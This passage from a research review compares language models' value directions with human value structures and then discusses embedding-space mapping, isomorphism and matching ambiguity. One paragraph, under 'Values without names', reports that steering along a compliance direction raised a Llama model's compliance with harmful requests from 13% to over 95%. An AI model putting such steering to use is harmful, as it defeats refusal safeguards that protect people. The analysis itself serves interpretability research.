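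The table gives the correlations for seven ways of making a direction and for the model's raw activations. "Gain" is the percentage-point increase in how often the model chose the value-expressing answer when the researchers steered it with the direction.

| Method | Correlation, Qwen base | Correlation, Qwen instruction-tuned | Correlation, Llama base | Gain, Qwen base | Gain, Llama base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
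| Raw activations | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | – | – |
| **Computed from activations** | | | | | |
| SAS | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| CAA | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| **Trained to change behaviour** | | | | | |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
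| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

CAA is the average difference between the two kinds of answer, and SAS computes a similar difference from sparse autoencoder features. OPT instead adjusts a vector until the model prefers the value-expressing answer, so it can produce any vector that has this effect, whether or not the model normally uses that vector to represent the value. On Qwen, most of the behaviour-trained directions steered about as well as the others but showed almost none of the circle's structure. On Llama, three of the four activation-based methods steered more than twice as well. The Qwen result is further evidence that a direction's strong effect on behaviour is a poor guide to what it represents.

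Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, weakened the structure found by every method that had found any. People mostly use tuned models, so 0.33 is the more relevant figure for checking a deployed system. With CAA, the correlation rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen 3.5 model tested (0.8 billion parameters) to 0.46 in the largest (9 billion). But Gemma 4, which is larger still at 31 billion parameters, reached only 0.38.

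### How strong is a correlation of 0.51?

The reported p-value for the best result is below 10⁻¹³, but the calculation treats the 190 pairs as independent observations. They are not independent, because they all come from the same 20 directions, and one badly estimated direction affects 19 pairs. A better test would shuffle the order of the values around the circle many times and count how often a shuffled circle fits as well as the original. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) uses a shuffled circle as a control for a program that detects values in text.

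The crowdworkers' labels may also account for some of the structure. One argument can express several values, so the 9,324 arguments in the source collection became 25,517 examples. If crowdworkers often gave the same argument both "tolerance" and "concern for others", that overlap could make the two directions similar regardless of what the model represents. The researchers reran the analysis on a dataset where about half the arguments had only one label. On Qwen, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS and from 0.46 to 0.32 for CAA. It also fell for raw activations, from 0.22 to 0.12, so the researchers attribute the drop partly to the change in examples. The activation-based methods still did much better than the behaviour-trained ones, but the size of the correlation seems to depend a good deal on how people labelled the data.

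Paraphrasing all the texts made less difference, as did using a new set of 200 examples per value. The new set supposedly didn't overlap with the first, but two separate sets would require 400 examples per value, and the published counts for hedonism and interpersonal conformity are only 296 and 336.

This comparison uses an idealised circle of human values, which real people fit only approximately. *Value Faces* (2026) measured the values that people showed in conversations. The correlation between two values fell from 0.26 for neighbours on the circle to −0.17 for opposites, and the rank correlation between distance on the circle and similarity was −0.54. That is about as strong as the best model result, with the sign reversed because it uses distance. This suggests that a correlation of 1 is the wrong standard for models, although the two studies measured different things, so their results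 don't show that the model fits the circle as well as people do.

*Steering Geometry* also reports behavioural evidence for the circle. The researchers steered a model towards one value and measured how often it then chose answers expressing each of the others. The theory predicts a positive effect on neighbouring values that declines with distance and becomes negative for opposites. They averaged the effects at each of the ten possible distances and computed the rank correlation with the predicted order. On Qwen, the correlations were 0.33 to 0.83 for activation-based directions and 0.08 to 0.20 for behaviour-trained ones. On Llama, they were negative for the behaviour-trained directions. Some of this pattern follows from the cosines, because a step along one direction is also a step along any direction that overlaps with it. The results still show that the overlaps affect the model's choices.

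### Shared axes and the Procrustes comparison

A model can express a value unprompted or because someone told it to. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction for each case. They gave models 26,334 questions from real conversations, with and without an instruction to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten original values, and had another model judge which responses expressed the value. In both conditions, they calculated the direction as the difference between responses that expressed the value and those that didn't.

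For each value, a singular value decomposition of the two directions gave a shared axis for what they have in common and a difference axis for how they diverge. The human side of the comparison is again Schwartz's theoretical circle. In a two-dimensional plot for one Qwen model, the ten shared axes formed clusters that fitted Schwartz's broader groups, while the difference axes showed no such pattern.

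The Procrustes scores are less impressive than the plot. A score of 1 means the axes fit the circle perfectly after rotation and scaling.

| Model | Shared axes | Random directions | Shared axes with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.294 | 0.231 | 0.170 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.244 | 0.239 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.254 | 0.247 | 0.165 |

All three models scored higher than the shuffled labels, but only the larger Qwen model clearly beat random directions. For the other two, the confidence intervals overlap almost completely with those for random directions. Merging the ten values into four groups raised the scores to between 0.60 and 0.71, but random directions also scored 0.53 to 0.56, because four points are easy to fit. Han and colleagues support the contrast with the difference axes only with a plot, so the size of the gap between the two kinds of axis on a common scale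 is unknown. These results are weak evidence for the circle in the larger Qwen model and hardly any evidence for it in the other two.

### Is the encoding of moral foundations "isomorphic to human judgment"?

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* makes the boldest claim in this area, that the 14 models it studied encode moral concepts in a way that is "isomorphic to human judgment". Its human data are raters' labels of which moral foundation each Reddit post was about.

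The researchers built a direction for each of the five foundations from short moral scenarios, then measured how far the labelled posts lay along it. In all seven base models, posts about each foundation tended to lie further along the matching direction than comparison posts did. The minimum standard was modest, since a randomly chosen post about the foundation only had to score above a randomly chosen comparison post more than 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. The researchers also used the layer with the greatest separation and kept only posts with clear labels, and both choices make a positive result more likely.

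Separating posts in this way falls well short of establishing an isomorphism, which also requires the relations between the foundations to match. A model could distinguish posts about care and posts about loyalty from the comparison posts, yet place care closer to loyalty than to fairness. The paper's main results establish that the directions carry information about human labels, and its steering experiments show that they affect answers to a moral questionnaire, but neither finding justifies the term "isomorphic". *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), a study of ethical reasoning in one model, explicitly avoids claiming a structural analogy with human moral thinking.

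In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested the relations more directly, using the theory as the human side of the comparison. The study trained a separate probe for each of six foundations on pairs of model-written sentences, one moral and one neutral, and compared the probes' directions. In the main model, the average cosine between foundations was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic. So the foundations are distinct but have something in common. Reblitz-Richardson notes that the common element could be emotional charge rather than morality, since moral sentences tend to be more emotional than neutral ones.

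The choice of neutral text strongly affects how similar concepts appear. When the six non-moral concepts shared one set of neutral sentences, their average cosine similarity rose from 0.013 to 0.53. Researchers who contrast every value with the same neutral texts could easily mistake this similarity for a general concept of morality.

The directions showed no sign of the division into individualizing and binding foundations. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which crosses the divide. However, six foundations are too few to settle the question. They can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would have given a p-value of 0.10. *Steering Geometry* used the revised foundations and did find slightly higher similarity within the two groups than between them, by 0.04 to 0.10. Its groups had two and four members, which allows 15 splits, so a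 perfect match in one model would also have missed the usual 0.05 threshold.

### What questionnaires add

Other studies compare models' answers with people's, which tests behaviour rather than activations. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly values power, for example, and described what that means. They then gave each model a standard 40-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values. After repeating this for all ten values, they calculated how the models' ratings of the values correlated. They turned these correlations and those from published human surveys into two-dimensional maps, then aligned the maps with Procrustes. The scores ranged from 71 to 88 out of 100.

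These scores are far higher than those of Han and colleagues' shared axes, but the prompts may have supplied part of the structure. A model prompted to play someone who values tradition has to infer that this person probably also values conformity. The scores are good evidence that models have learned how human values go together, but they don't show that the models' own value concepts are arranged the same way.

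Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, avoided such role-play. They had 35 people and 12 models sort the same 140 moral statements into nine columns, from highest to lowest priority. Each column had a fixed quota, so nobody could give every statement high priority. The researchers extracted three typical rankings from the people's responses and compared the models with those. They found large differences between model families, and some models with good overall scores matched people poorly on particular groups of values.

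In that comparison, though, the human structure comes from disagreements between people, while each model's structure comes from variation between its repeated runs. Some models gave nearly the same ranking every time, which left little variation to analyse. The three human rankings were stable when the researchers left out one person at a time, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.997, but each reduced sample still included 34 of the 35 people. Estimating a human ceiling would require comparing two separate groups of people.

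People and models may use the same value words differently. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 moral dilemmas from Reddit, along with commenters' verdicts and reasons, and asked models for the same. People and models shared nine of their ten most frequent values, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

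Models' priorities can also move further from people's as their representations of values get closer to people's. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most models give more weight to care and fairness, and less to authority, loyalty and sanctity, than its human baseline. Larger and more capable models were further from the baseline, whereas in *Steering Geometry* larger models generally fitted the circle better. These results are compatible because a model can have the same concept of loyalty as people do but give it less weight.

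The human reference data can also depend on language models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) takes people's answers from the World Values Survey but uses a majority vote of language models to decide which of Schwartz's values each question measures. If the models misclassify a question in the same way, their error becomes part of the human reference data.

### Values without names

All these studies start with named human values instead of taking an unlabelled direction and looking for its human counterpart. They therefore share the bias towards human labels that Pierucci and colleagues describe, and would miss a value that people have no word for. *Steering Geometry* also shows that methods can produce a direction for each named value even when the set of directions has almost no human-like structure.

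Some studies only partly avoid starting from human value concepts. Sparse autoencoders learn their features without labels, but *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* examined only the features closest to its named directions. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work by Biedma and others that built a list of values from words that models generated, without starting from a human theory. This method could reveal unusual priorities, but only those the models can put into words.

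Han and colleagues found an unlabelled direction by accident. When they subtracted each value's unprompted direction from its prompted one, the ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.476. Their shared direction doesn't correspond to any value in Schwartz's theory. The researchers guessed that it made models more compliant with instructions, and tested this by steering with it. On one set of harmful requests, steering raised the share for which a Llama model complied with at least one of nine prompts from 13% to over 95%. They identified what the direction does by experiment, without mapping it to human concepts, and found that it was a disposition rather than a value. Still, the case shows that a set of "value directions" can contain something important that isn't covered by any of the labels.

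Models may also represent moral dilemmas in ways that moral foundations theory doesn't capture. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on conflicts between two foundations, such as care against authority. Only about 12% of each resulting direction's squared length lay in the plane of the two foundation directions. The remaining 88% could reflect the conflict itself, a concept the theory lacks, or noise from the small number of examples.

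### A direct test

A more direct test would treat the values as unknown and try to identify them. The researcher would learn a map between a model's concept space and people's from concepts unrelated to values, then use it to find the human counterpart of each value direction. The researcher would use the names of the values only to score the answers.

Suppose the researcher chooses 40 values and 400 ordinary concepts, such as tools, weather, occupations and emotions. Participants judge how similar each of the 440 concepts is to 30 reference concepts, so one full set takes 13,200 judgments. Each concept's 30 similarities are its human coordinates. For the model, the researcher computes a direction for every concept using the same kind of contrasting texts, each with its own matched neutral version, then compresses the directions to 30 dimensions.

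An orthogonal Procrustes map fitted on the 400 ordinary concepts then maps each value direction into the human space. The researcher ranks all 440 concepts by their similarity to the mapped direction and counts how often the right value comes first. This is harder than ranking only the 40 values, but it would show when a supposed direction for fairness is closest to a non-moral concept such as equality of size. The ordinary concepts also fix the map's orientation, which the Schwartz circle can't do alone because it is symmetric.

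To estimate the human ceiling, the researcher runs the same procedure between two separate groups of people, each with as many judgments as the group compared with the model. If the procedure correctly matches 24 of 40 values between the two groups and 18 of 40 between the model and people, the ceiling is 60% and the model's rate is 45%. With only 40 values, each percentage has a standard error of about 8 points, so the researcher would want to repeat the test with several models and several pairs of groups before drawing strong conclusions from the gap.

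The main difficulty is that ordinary concepts may not cover the part of the space where values differ. Reblitz-Richardson's finding that moral directions share a component absent from tense and topic makes this a real possibility. If the columns of P are the 30 perpendicular unit vectors that the compression keeps, the share of a value direction v that survives is

‖Pᵀv‖² / ‖v‖².

If this share is 0.1, nine-tenths of the direction's squared length is lost before the map is applied, so a wrong match is weak evidence about whether a counterpart exists. Adding anchors about promises or theft would raise the share but also leak information about the values the test is supposed to hold out. Anchors about emotions and social roles are a reasonable compromise. The researcher should also hold out some abstract concepts without moral content, such as probability. If the map fails on those as well,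 the problem is probably with abstract concepts in general.

If a map passes, researchers could apply it to an unlabeled direction. They would first need a similarity cutoff for rejecting poor matches, and directions whose function is already known could help set it. Han and colleagues' compliance direction would be a good one to include, because a confident match to benevolence or tradition would be wrong.

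## How does mapping fail when the spaces have different structures?

A researcher who fits a rotation on ordinary concepts and then applies it to value concepts is relying on the two spaces being at least roughly isomorphic. Two spaces are exactly isomorphic when some one-to-one matching ψ between their items preserves every distance:

d_X(x, x′) = d_Y(ψ(x), ψ(x′)) for every x and x′.

Mathematicians call such a matching an isometry. Marchisio, Verma and colleagues (2022) point out in *IsoVec* that language researchers use "isomorphic" more loosely, for spaces with similar geometry, and treat it as a matter of degree. One way to define this similarity precisely is to let each distance change by at most a small amount ε.

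### A triangle and a line

Suppose people find honesty, fairness and loyalty equally different from one another, so the three concepts form a triangle with sides of 1. A model stores its versions on a straight line with a spacing of 1 and fairness in the middle, which puts honesty and loyalty 2 apart. With each set centred on its average, and the concepts in the order honesty, fairness, loyalty,

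X = [[−1, 0], [0, 0], [1, 0]], Y = [[−0.5, −0.29], [0, 0.58], [0.5, −0.29]], XᵀY = [[1, 0], [0, 0]].

The singular values of XᵀY are 1 and 0, so the squared error after the best rotation is

‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 Σᵢ σᵢ = 2 + 1 − 2 = 1.

The triangle's total variance, ‖Y‖², is also 1, so a map that sent all three concepts to the centre of the triangle without using the model would do just as well.

A nearest-neighbour lookup still returns a match for each concept. Honesty and loyalty land closest to their true counterparts, but fairness lands at the centre, 0.58 from every corner, so even slight noise can change its match. Shrinking the model's space by half lowers the error to 0.5 but leaves fairness at the centre. No linear map achieves a lower error, because linear maps keep straight lines straight. Without known pairs, all six possible matchings fit equally badly, so GWOT cannot identify the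 right one.

### Three measures of mismatch

The eigenvalue comparison comes from *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018), by Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić. It turns each space into a graph by linking items to their nearest neighbours. The graph's Laplacian is a matrix with each item's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for each linked pair. Its eigenvalues summarise the shape of the graph and don't depend on the order of the items. The score is

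Δ = Σᵢ (λᵢ − μᵢ)²,

where λᵢ and μᵢ are the largest eigenvalues of the two graphs, enough of them to make up about 90% of the total. If we link concepts that are 1 apart, the triangle has eigenvalues 3, 3 and 0 and the line has 3, 1 and 0, so Δ = 4. Isomorphic graphs always have a Δ of 0, but so do some graphs with different structures.

To compute the Gromov-Hausdorff distance, align the two spaces as closely as an isometry allows, then measure the largest distance from any item in either space to its nearest neighbour in the other. For the triangle and the line, it is 0.58. Because only the largest distance counts, a single outlying concept can determine the result. Exact computation is intractable for large vocabularies, so researchers approximate it.

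The third measure, relational similarity, is the correlation between the two spaces' cosines for the same pairs of items. It is a form of RSA and requires knowing which items correspond across the spaces. It is undefined for the triangle because all pairs of corners are equally similar, so their cosines do not vary.

These measures predict large differences in mapping accuracy fairly well. In *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*, Patra, Moniz and colleagues (2019) found a Gromov-Hausdorff distance of 0.17 between English and French and 0.92 between English and Korean. With no known word pairs, MUSE translated 82.3% of words correctly for French and 5.1% for Korean. The measures do much worse at ranking similar cases, so a researcher could use them to identify a pair of spaces likely to map very badly, but not to choose between two plausible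 pairs. When Marchisio and colleagues compared 25 training runs for each of three language pairs, higher relational similarity went with lower accuracy for Ukrainian and Tamil (a correlation of −0.54 in both) and was unrelated to accuracy for Bengali.

### Distant languages and mismatched text

Even closely related languages fail the strict test of isomorphism. Søgaard and colleagues compared neighbour graphs for common English nouns and their Spanish translations, and found that the graphs were isomorphic in only one of ten random samples. They then compared MUSE, run without known pairs, with a Procrustes map that used identically spelled words as anchors. The table gives precision at 1 as a percentage.

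| From English to | No known pairs | Identical words as anchors | Eigenvalue difference Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 | 2.07 |
| Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 | 3.27 |
| Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 | 3.14 |
| Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 | 5.01 |
| Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 | 6.61 |
| Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 | 7.33 |

In the lower rows, the fall from about 82% to 28–43% with anchors suggests a difference in structure, or at least in the quality of the vectors. The further fall to zero is a failure of the search, since a usable map existed and MUSE didn't find it. About one in ten runs for Greek, Estonian and Finnish did reach roughly the Turkish level. *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2020) traces similar failures, such as 0% for English and Japanese, to a first guess too poor for self-learning to improve.

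Mapping can fail even between similar languages if the vectors come from different sources. Søgaard and colleagues trained English and Spanish embeddings on parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia and medical documents. Unsupervised mapping worked when both languages used the same kind of text, but accuracy was close to zero when they didn't. Accuracy also fell from 81.9% to 0.0% when the Spanish vectors came from a different training algorithm, although those vectors did about as well as the originals on tests of Spanish word similarity. So the method can fail even when both representations are good and cover much the same vocabulary. A language model's activations and a table of human ratings come from processes that differ far more than these two algorithms.

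### How much of the mismatch comes from training?

*Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard, 2020) attributes poor mapping between languages mostly to training data rather than to differences between the languages themselves. The study scored maps by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a correct first guess, 1/2 for a correct second guess and so on. Maps from English scored 0.757 for Spanish and 0.466 for Basque, a gap of 0.291. Using equal amounts of text cut the gap to 0.251, and matching the topics cut it to 0.243. Reducing every word to its dictionary form, which removes much of the difference in grammar, left a gap of 0.129.

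That last step narrowed the gap by making Spanish worse (0.663 to 0.533) without improving Basque, so it is less impressive than it looks. The comparison with Quechua is more convincing. When Spanish was limited to as much text as the small Quechua Wikipedia provides, it scored 0.037, while Quechua scored 0.054. The researchers also mapped English to English, so that the languages could not differ. The map was perfect for common words only once the smaller collection had a million sentences, and for rare words only once it had five million.

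*Analyzing the Limitations of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Mappings* (Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues, 2019) used the same text to compare mapping with joint training, which learns both languages together from translated sentences. For Finnish and English, joint training raised precision at 1 from 26.3% to 65.2% and cut the eigenvalue difference from 115.9 to 28.9. (The graphs here had 10,000 words, so these eigenvalue differences aren't comparable with those in the table.) Joint training also reduced the problem of hubs. After mapping, 10% of the Finnish words had their nearest neighbours among just 0.12% of the English words, compared with 0.45% after joint training. For Spanish, the gain in precision was only about three points.

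Finnish and English can share a space when they are trained jointly, and much of the mismatch arises when two systems learn separately. But the joint training also used word-by-word alignments of the translated sentences, which pushed the two languages together from the start. A person and a finished language model have already learned separately, so nobody can train them jointly.

*IsoVec* needs less. It trains one language's embeddings towards a fixed English space by minimising

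L = (1 − β) L_words + β L_iso,

where the first term is the usual word-prediction loss, the second penalises a lack of isomorphism and β sets the balance. One version of the penalty uses no known pairs. It sorts the cosines among 2,000 common words in each language and rewards a high correlation between the two sorted lists. In a hard case, where the English vectors came from another kind of text and another program, ordinary unsupervised mapping scored 0.0% for Bengali, Ukrainian and Tamil. With the penalty, the scores were 13.5%, 13.1% and 6.8%. A dictionary helped further, but no version exceeded about 17%.

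Like other ways of increasing alignment, the method changes the system under study, so it could help a developer build a model but not help an auditor inspect one.

### A missing concept looks like a found one

For anyone checking a model's values, the most dangerous failure occurs when a concept has no counterpart in the other space, because a nearest-neighbour lookup still returns a match, and that match may look reasonable.

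Researchers have studied this problem directly when matching knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts about people, places and events. They call an item with no counterpart a dangling entity. According to *Investigating Graph Structure Information for Entity Alignment with Dangling Cases* (2023), nearly all earlier work assumed that every item had a partner. In the Chinese–English examples in *Dangling-Aware Entity Alignment with Mixed High-Order Proximities* (2022), an earlier method matched dangling entities to similar but different ones, such as one college to another, with cosine similarities above 0.7. A similarity cutoff of 0.6 would have made early word-translation maps more precise, but it would not have removed these errors.

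The paper's remedy is to check the match in reverse, by looking for the model direction that best matches the human concept. Suppose a model has a disposition to defer to whoever wrote the prompt, and its direction maps to human loyalty with a cosine of 0.72. If the model's own loyalty direction maps there with a cosine of 0.85, human loyalty has a better match and the first one is suspect. This check works only if the researcher has also found the model's loyalty direction, since otherwise there is no better match to expose the false one. Some cases are hard even with such checks. *Lambda* (2024) found that some dangling entities, which have no counterpart, sit among the matchable ones in its learned space, with no clean boundary between them.

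A researcher can estimate the risk of false matches by testing ordinary concepts with known counterparts, such as "hammer". They delete each counterpart from the human list, then record which concept the lookup returns instead and its cosine similarity. If "hammer" maps to "screwdriver" at 0.75, then a match between a value and "loyalty" at 0.75 is weak evidence that the two correspond. A cutoff learned from tools could be too lenient for values, though, because values may be closer together.

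### One concept split into several

Sometimes one concept corresponds to several in the other space. Vulić and colleagues give the example of the Spanish *dedo*, which covers both fingers and toes. They consider such cases relatively rare between languages, but these may be more common among values, since psychologists disagree about whether fairness is one concept or divides into equality and proportionality.

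A strict one-to-one matching works badly when one space divides the same content into more parts than the other. *Convergent Learning* (2015) gives the hypothetical example of two image networks that cover the same range of faces, one with six filters and the other with five. Five of the six filters might be matched sensibly, but the sixth would be paired with something almost unrelated. Similarly, if a model has separate directions for equality and proportionality but the human list has only "fairness", one direction is matched to fairness and the other might be matched to honesty.

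The usual alternative is semi-matching, which matches each item to its best partner even if another item has the same one. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) notes that this suits systems of different sizes, because items in the larger one can stay unmatched. Both of the model's directions could then map to fairness. This is more accurate, but it hides the difference between the two directions, which may be what matters. Paying everyone the same regardless of work satisfies equality but violates proportionality, so a researcher who labels both directions "fairness" can't predict how steering with either will affect the model's judgment.

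### Maps that are right only in some places

A map can also be accurate in one part of a space and badly wrong elsewhere. Nakashole and Flauger (2018), in *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation*, fitted separate English–German maps to seven neighbourhoods of related words and counted a translation as correct if it was among the first ten guesses. The map fitted around "multivitamins" translated 68.2% of words correctly in its own neighbourhood and 67.3% in the one around "antibiotic". It translated only 14.7% correctly in the neighbourhood around "dinosaur", compared with 77.1% for the map fitted to that neighbourhood.

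This alone doesn't show that the true relation is nonlinear, because a map fitted to words about vitamins is largely arbitrary in the dimensions those words don't span. A single map fitted to all seven neighbourhoods provides better evidence. It scored lower than the local map in every neighbourhood, with 63.2% around "dinosaur" and 38.5% around "Copenhagen", where the local map scored 67.4%. The pattern was less consistent in Swedish, where the single map did slightly better in three of seven neighbourhoods.

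A map fitted on tools, weather and occupations may fail in the same way when applied to values, which is another reason to hold out whole topics when testing it.

Averages can also hide errors on rare items. In experiments by Vulić and colleagues, accuracy on common Spanish words levelled off after one to two million sentences, while accuracy on rarer words kept improving until about ten million. Standard test dictionaries contain mostly common words, so they miss much of this difference. The two measures of isomorphism gave conflicting results for common and rare words. Between fully trained English and Spanish spaces, relational similarity was better for common words than for rare ones (0.652 against 0.559), but the Gromov-Hausdorff distance was worse (0.274 against 0.205).

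A map of values could place murder, theft and lying correctly but misplace duties to future generations, which people write about less often. The human data may not be weaker for rare concepts, because researchers can collect as many survey judgments about them as about common ones.

### What the remedies cost

Known pairs help most with the search. For English and Korean, Patra and colleagues report that supervised methods and their own mixed method reached 35% to 40%, compared with 5.1% for MUSE without a dictionary. Pairs also correct errors within a group of similar items. The unsupervised map translated "aunt" into the Russian for "grandmother" and "comedian" into the Russian for "actor", and a small dictionary fixed both errors. GWOT similarly did better on categories of emotion than on single video clips. But pairs don't remove the structural difference itself, since Korean still reached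 only 40%, compared with about 84% for French. Pooling several encoders, as ConsensusAlign does, has a similar limit because it can't average away a difference that all the encoders share.

More flexible maps do address differences in structure. Peng, Stevenson and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Linearity of Cross-Lingual Word Embedding Mappings*, prove that the true map between two spaces is linear if and only if both preserve the same analogies. For example, if the step from "honest" to "liar" equals the step from "fair" to "cheat" in the model's space but not in the human space, no linear map can place all four concepts correctly. Researchers can easily check this before choosing a kind of map if they already know the counterparts of the four concepts.

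When the check fails, one option is to learn several local maps instead of a single map, as *Multi-Adversarial Learning for Cross-Lingual Word Embeddings* (2020) does. Another is to learn a nonlinear map, as *LNMap* (2020) does with autoencoders. Both options need a lot of data. Nakashole and Flauger used 990 to 3,507 pairs for each German neighbourhood, and *LNMap* used dictionaries of 1,000 to 5,000 pairs. Dividing 400 ordinary concepts among seven regions would leave about 57 for each, and none of the regions would contain the values.

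Partial matching is the most direct answer to missing concepts. Ordinary optimal transport has to move all the weight, so every item gets a partner. Unbalanced transport replaces this rule with a penalty. In the form that *Shape-of-You* (2026) gives, it minimises

Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ Γᵢⱼ + ρ KL(r ‖ a) + ρ KL(c ‖ b),

where Cᵢⱼ is the cost of matching i to j, r and c are the amounts of weight that items actually send and receive, a and b are the amounts they are supposed to, and KL measures the gap between them. A very large ρ restores the ordinary problem, and a smaller one lets items drop out. Séjourné, Vialard and Peyré (2020), in *The Unbalanced Gromov Wasserstein Distance*, extend the idea to GWOT, so it needs only the distances within each space.

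A simpler penalty adds ρ for each unit of weight left unmatched on either side, so the method matches a pair only if its cost is below a cutoff of 2ρ. Séjourné and colleagues recommend tuning ρ on examples with known answers, which an unsupervised study of values doesn't have. Researchers could create some by deleting the partners of ordinary concepts, which should then go unmatched.

Dropping items also makes a good fit easier to get. In the triangle example, a method that may leave out one concept on each side can match two neighbouring points on the line to any two corners of the triangle with no error. There are 12 such matchings, and the distances give no reason to prefer one over another. Researchers should therefore report how many items a method left out along with how well the rest fit.

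Finding the best mapping also remains difficult. Tajmir Riahi and Dao Duc (2025), in *The Joint Gromov Wasserstein Objective for Multiple Object Matching*, matched 200 points on a noisy spiral to a similar spiral with 100 random points added. Two earlier partial methods sent 49% of the weight to the random points. The method of Séjourné and colleagues sent 33%, the same as spreading the weight evenly over all 300 points. The new method sent 0.9%. In this test, one of the two earlier methods was solving a problem equivalent to the new method's, so its failure came from the solver, and 50 random starts didn't fix it. The new method's set-up also specified how much of the target to leave unmatched, an advantage that a study of values would lack.

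Partial matching does work on some language tasks. *Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Unbalanced Word Alignment* (Arase, Bao and Yokoi, 2023) used it to align the words of two English sentences when some words had no counterpart. It was competitive with specialised methods, especially on datasets with many unmatched words. However, the words of both sentences were in one embedding space, so the method could compare them directly.

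### From languages to people and models

The geometric limits apply to any two spaces. A rotation cannot turn a line into a triangle, and a lookup cannot identify a missing concept without a rule for rejecting matches. The accuracy figures apply less generally, because both spaces they describe consist of word vectors learned from text.

Too little data may explain mismatches between people and models, as it does between languages, but this is a conjecture. Human coordinates often rest on a few judgments per pair, so they may resemble word vectors trained on too little text. A researcher can test this by refitting the map with a quarter, half and all of the judgments. If accuracy is still rising when all the judgments are used, poor data may account for some of the mismatch. If accuracy levels off earlier, a real difference in structure becomes more likely.

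The idea that a linear map can carry values at all is also an assumption. *Interpretation as Linear Transformation* (2025) models communication between minds using linear maps that carry desires and valuations as well as meanings. It defends this as a first-order approximation, since any smooth map is roughly linear near a given point. That argument supports using a linear map near familiar cases, but it doesn't show that the map will hold in unfamiliar ones, where checks on a model's values matter most.

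Nobody knows whether the similarity between human and model concept spaces is closer to that of English and Spanish or that of English and Korean. The closest available figure is the rank correlation of 0.51 between one model's value directions and the Schwartz circle, a kind of relational similarity. This is slightly below the 0.56 to 0.65 for English and Spanish. But Vulić and colleagues warn against comparing absolute scores even between language pairs, and the circle can't replace measured distances between human concepts.

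## Can a good structural fit still give the wrong match?

A map can fit perfectly and still be wrong, because several matchings may fit equally well. In the ideal Schwartz circle that *Steering Geometry* uses, for example, the 20 values are evenly spaced, so the similarity of two values depends only on how many steps apart they are. Suppose a model and a group of people both have exactly this structure, and a researcher knows the distances within each system but not which values correspond. Turning one circle by a single step matches every value to the wrong partner but changes no distances, so the fit is still perfect.

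The circle has 20 rotations, including the zero rotation, which is the correct matching, and 20 reflections. All 40 give an RSA correlation of 1.

| Matching | How many | Values matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct matching | 1 | 20 |
| Other rotations | 19 | 0 |
| Reflections through two opposite values | 10 | 2 |
| Reflections through the gaps between values | 10 | 0 |

A researcher who picks one of the 40 matchings at random will match one value in 20 correctly on average, no better than guessing. Proving that no other matching fits better wouldn't help, because 39 others fit just as well.

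The half turn is the most worrying of these errors because it swaps every value with its opposite, such as caring for one's group with dominance over others. In the plane of the circle, a half turn multiplies every vector by −1, which leaves all the cosines between vectors unchanged. A developer who used the resulting labels to steer a model towards care would steer it towards dominance instead.

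### What could break the tie?

Uneven spacing is one possible tie-breaker. If one value sits 6 degrees closer to the same neighbour in both circles, only the correct matching fits perfectly. But the half turn fits almost as well, with a root-mean-square difference of only 0.03 between matched cosines. If each system's measured cosines had random errors of about 0.1, at least one of the other 39 matchings would usually fit better than the correct one.

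Schwartz's grouping of the values into families is another source of unevenness. *Steering Geometry* also compared its directions with this grouping and found a best correlation of 0.39. But values in the same family are neighbours on the circle, so an even circle alone could produce much of that correlation.

Links to concepts outside the circle can give a larger margin. Suppose both systems place nursing close to care and far from dominance. After a half turn, the model's nursing concept would be next to human dominance, and the fit would no longer be perfect. The researcher doesn't need to know in advance which of the model's concepts is nursing, as long as its links to concepts such as hospitals and medicine identify it.

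*Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (Goldstone and Rogosky, 2002) showed how such indirect links can work. Its program, ABSURDIST, gives every possible match a strength between 0 and 1. A match gets stronger when its two concepts have similar distances to other concepts that the program is already starting to match, and weaker when either concept also has a strong match with a different concept.

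In one test, two of the five points in a system had the same four distances to the other points: 187, 278, 333 and 400. VecMap's first step compares sorted lists of similarities, so it could not distinguish them. ABSURDIST matched both correctly every time, because the points at those distances from one had different relations from the points at the same distances from the other. The ideal circle has no such differences, since a rotation preserves both direct and indirect relations.

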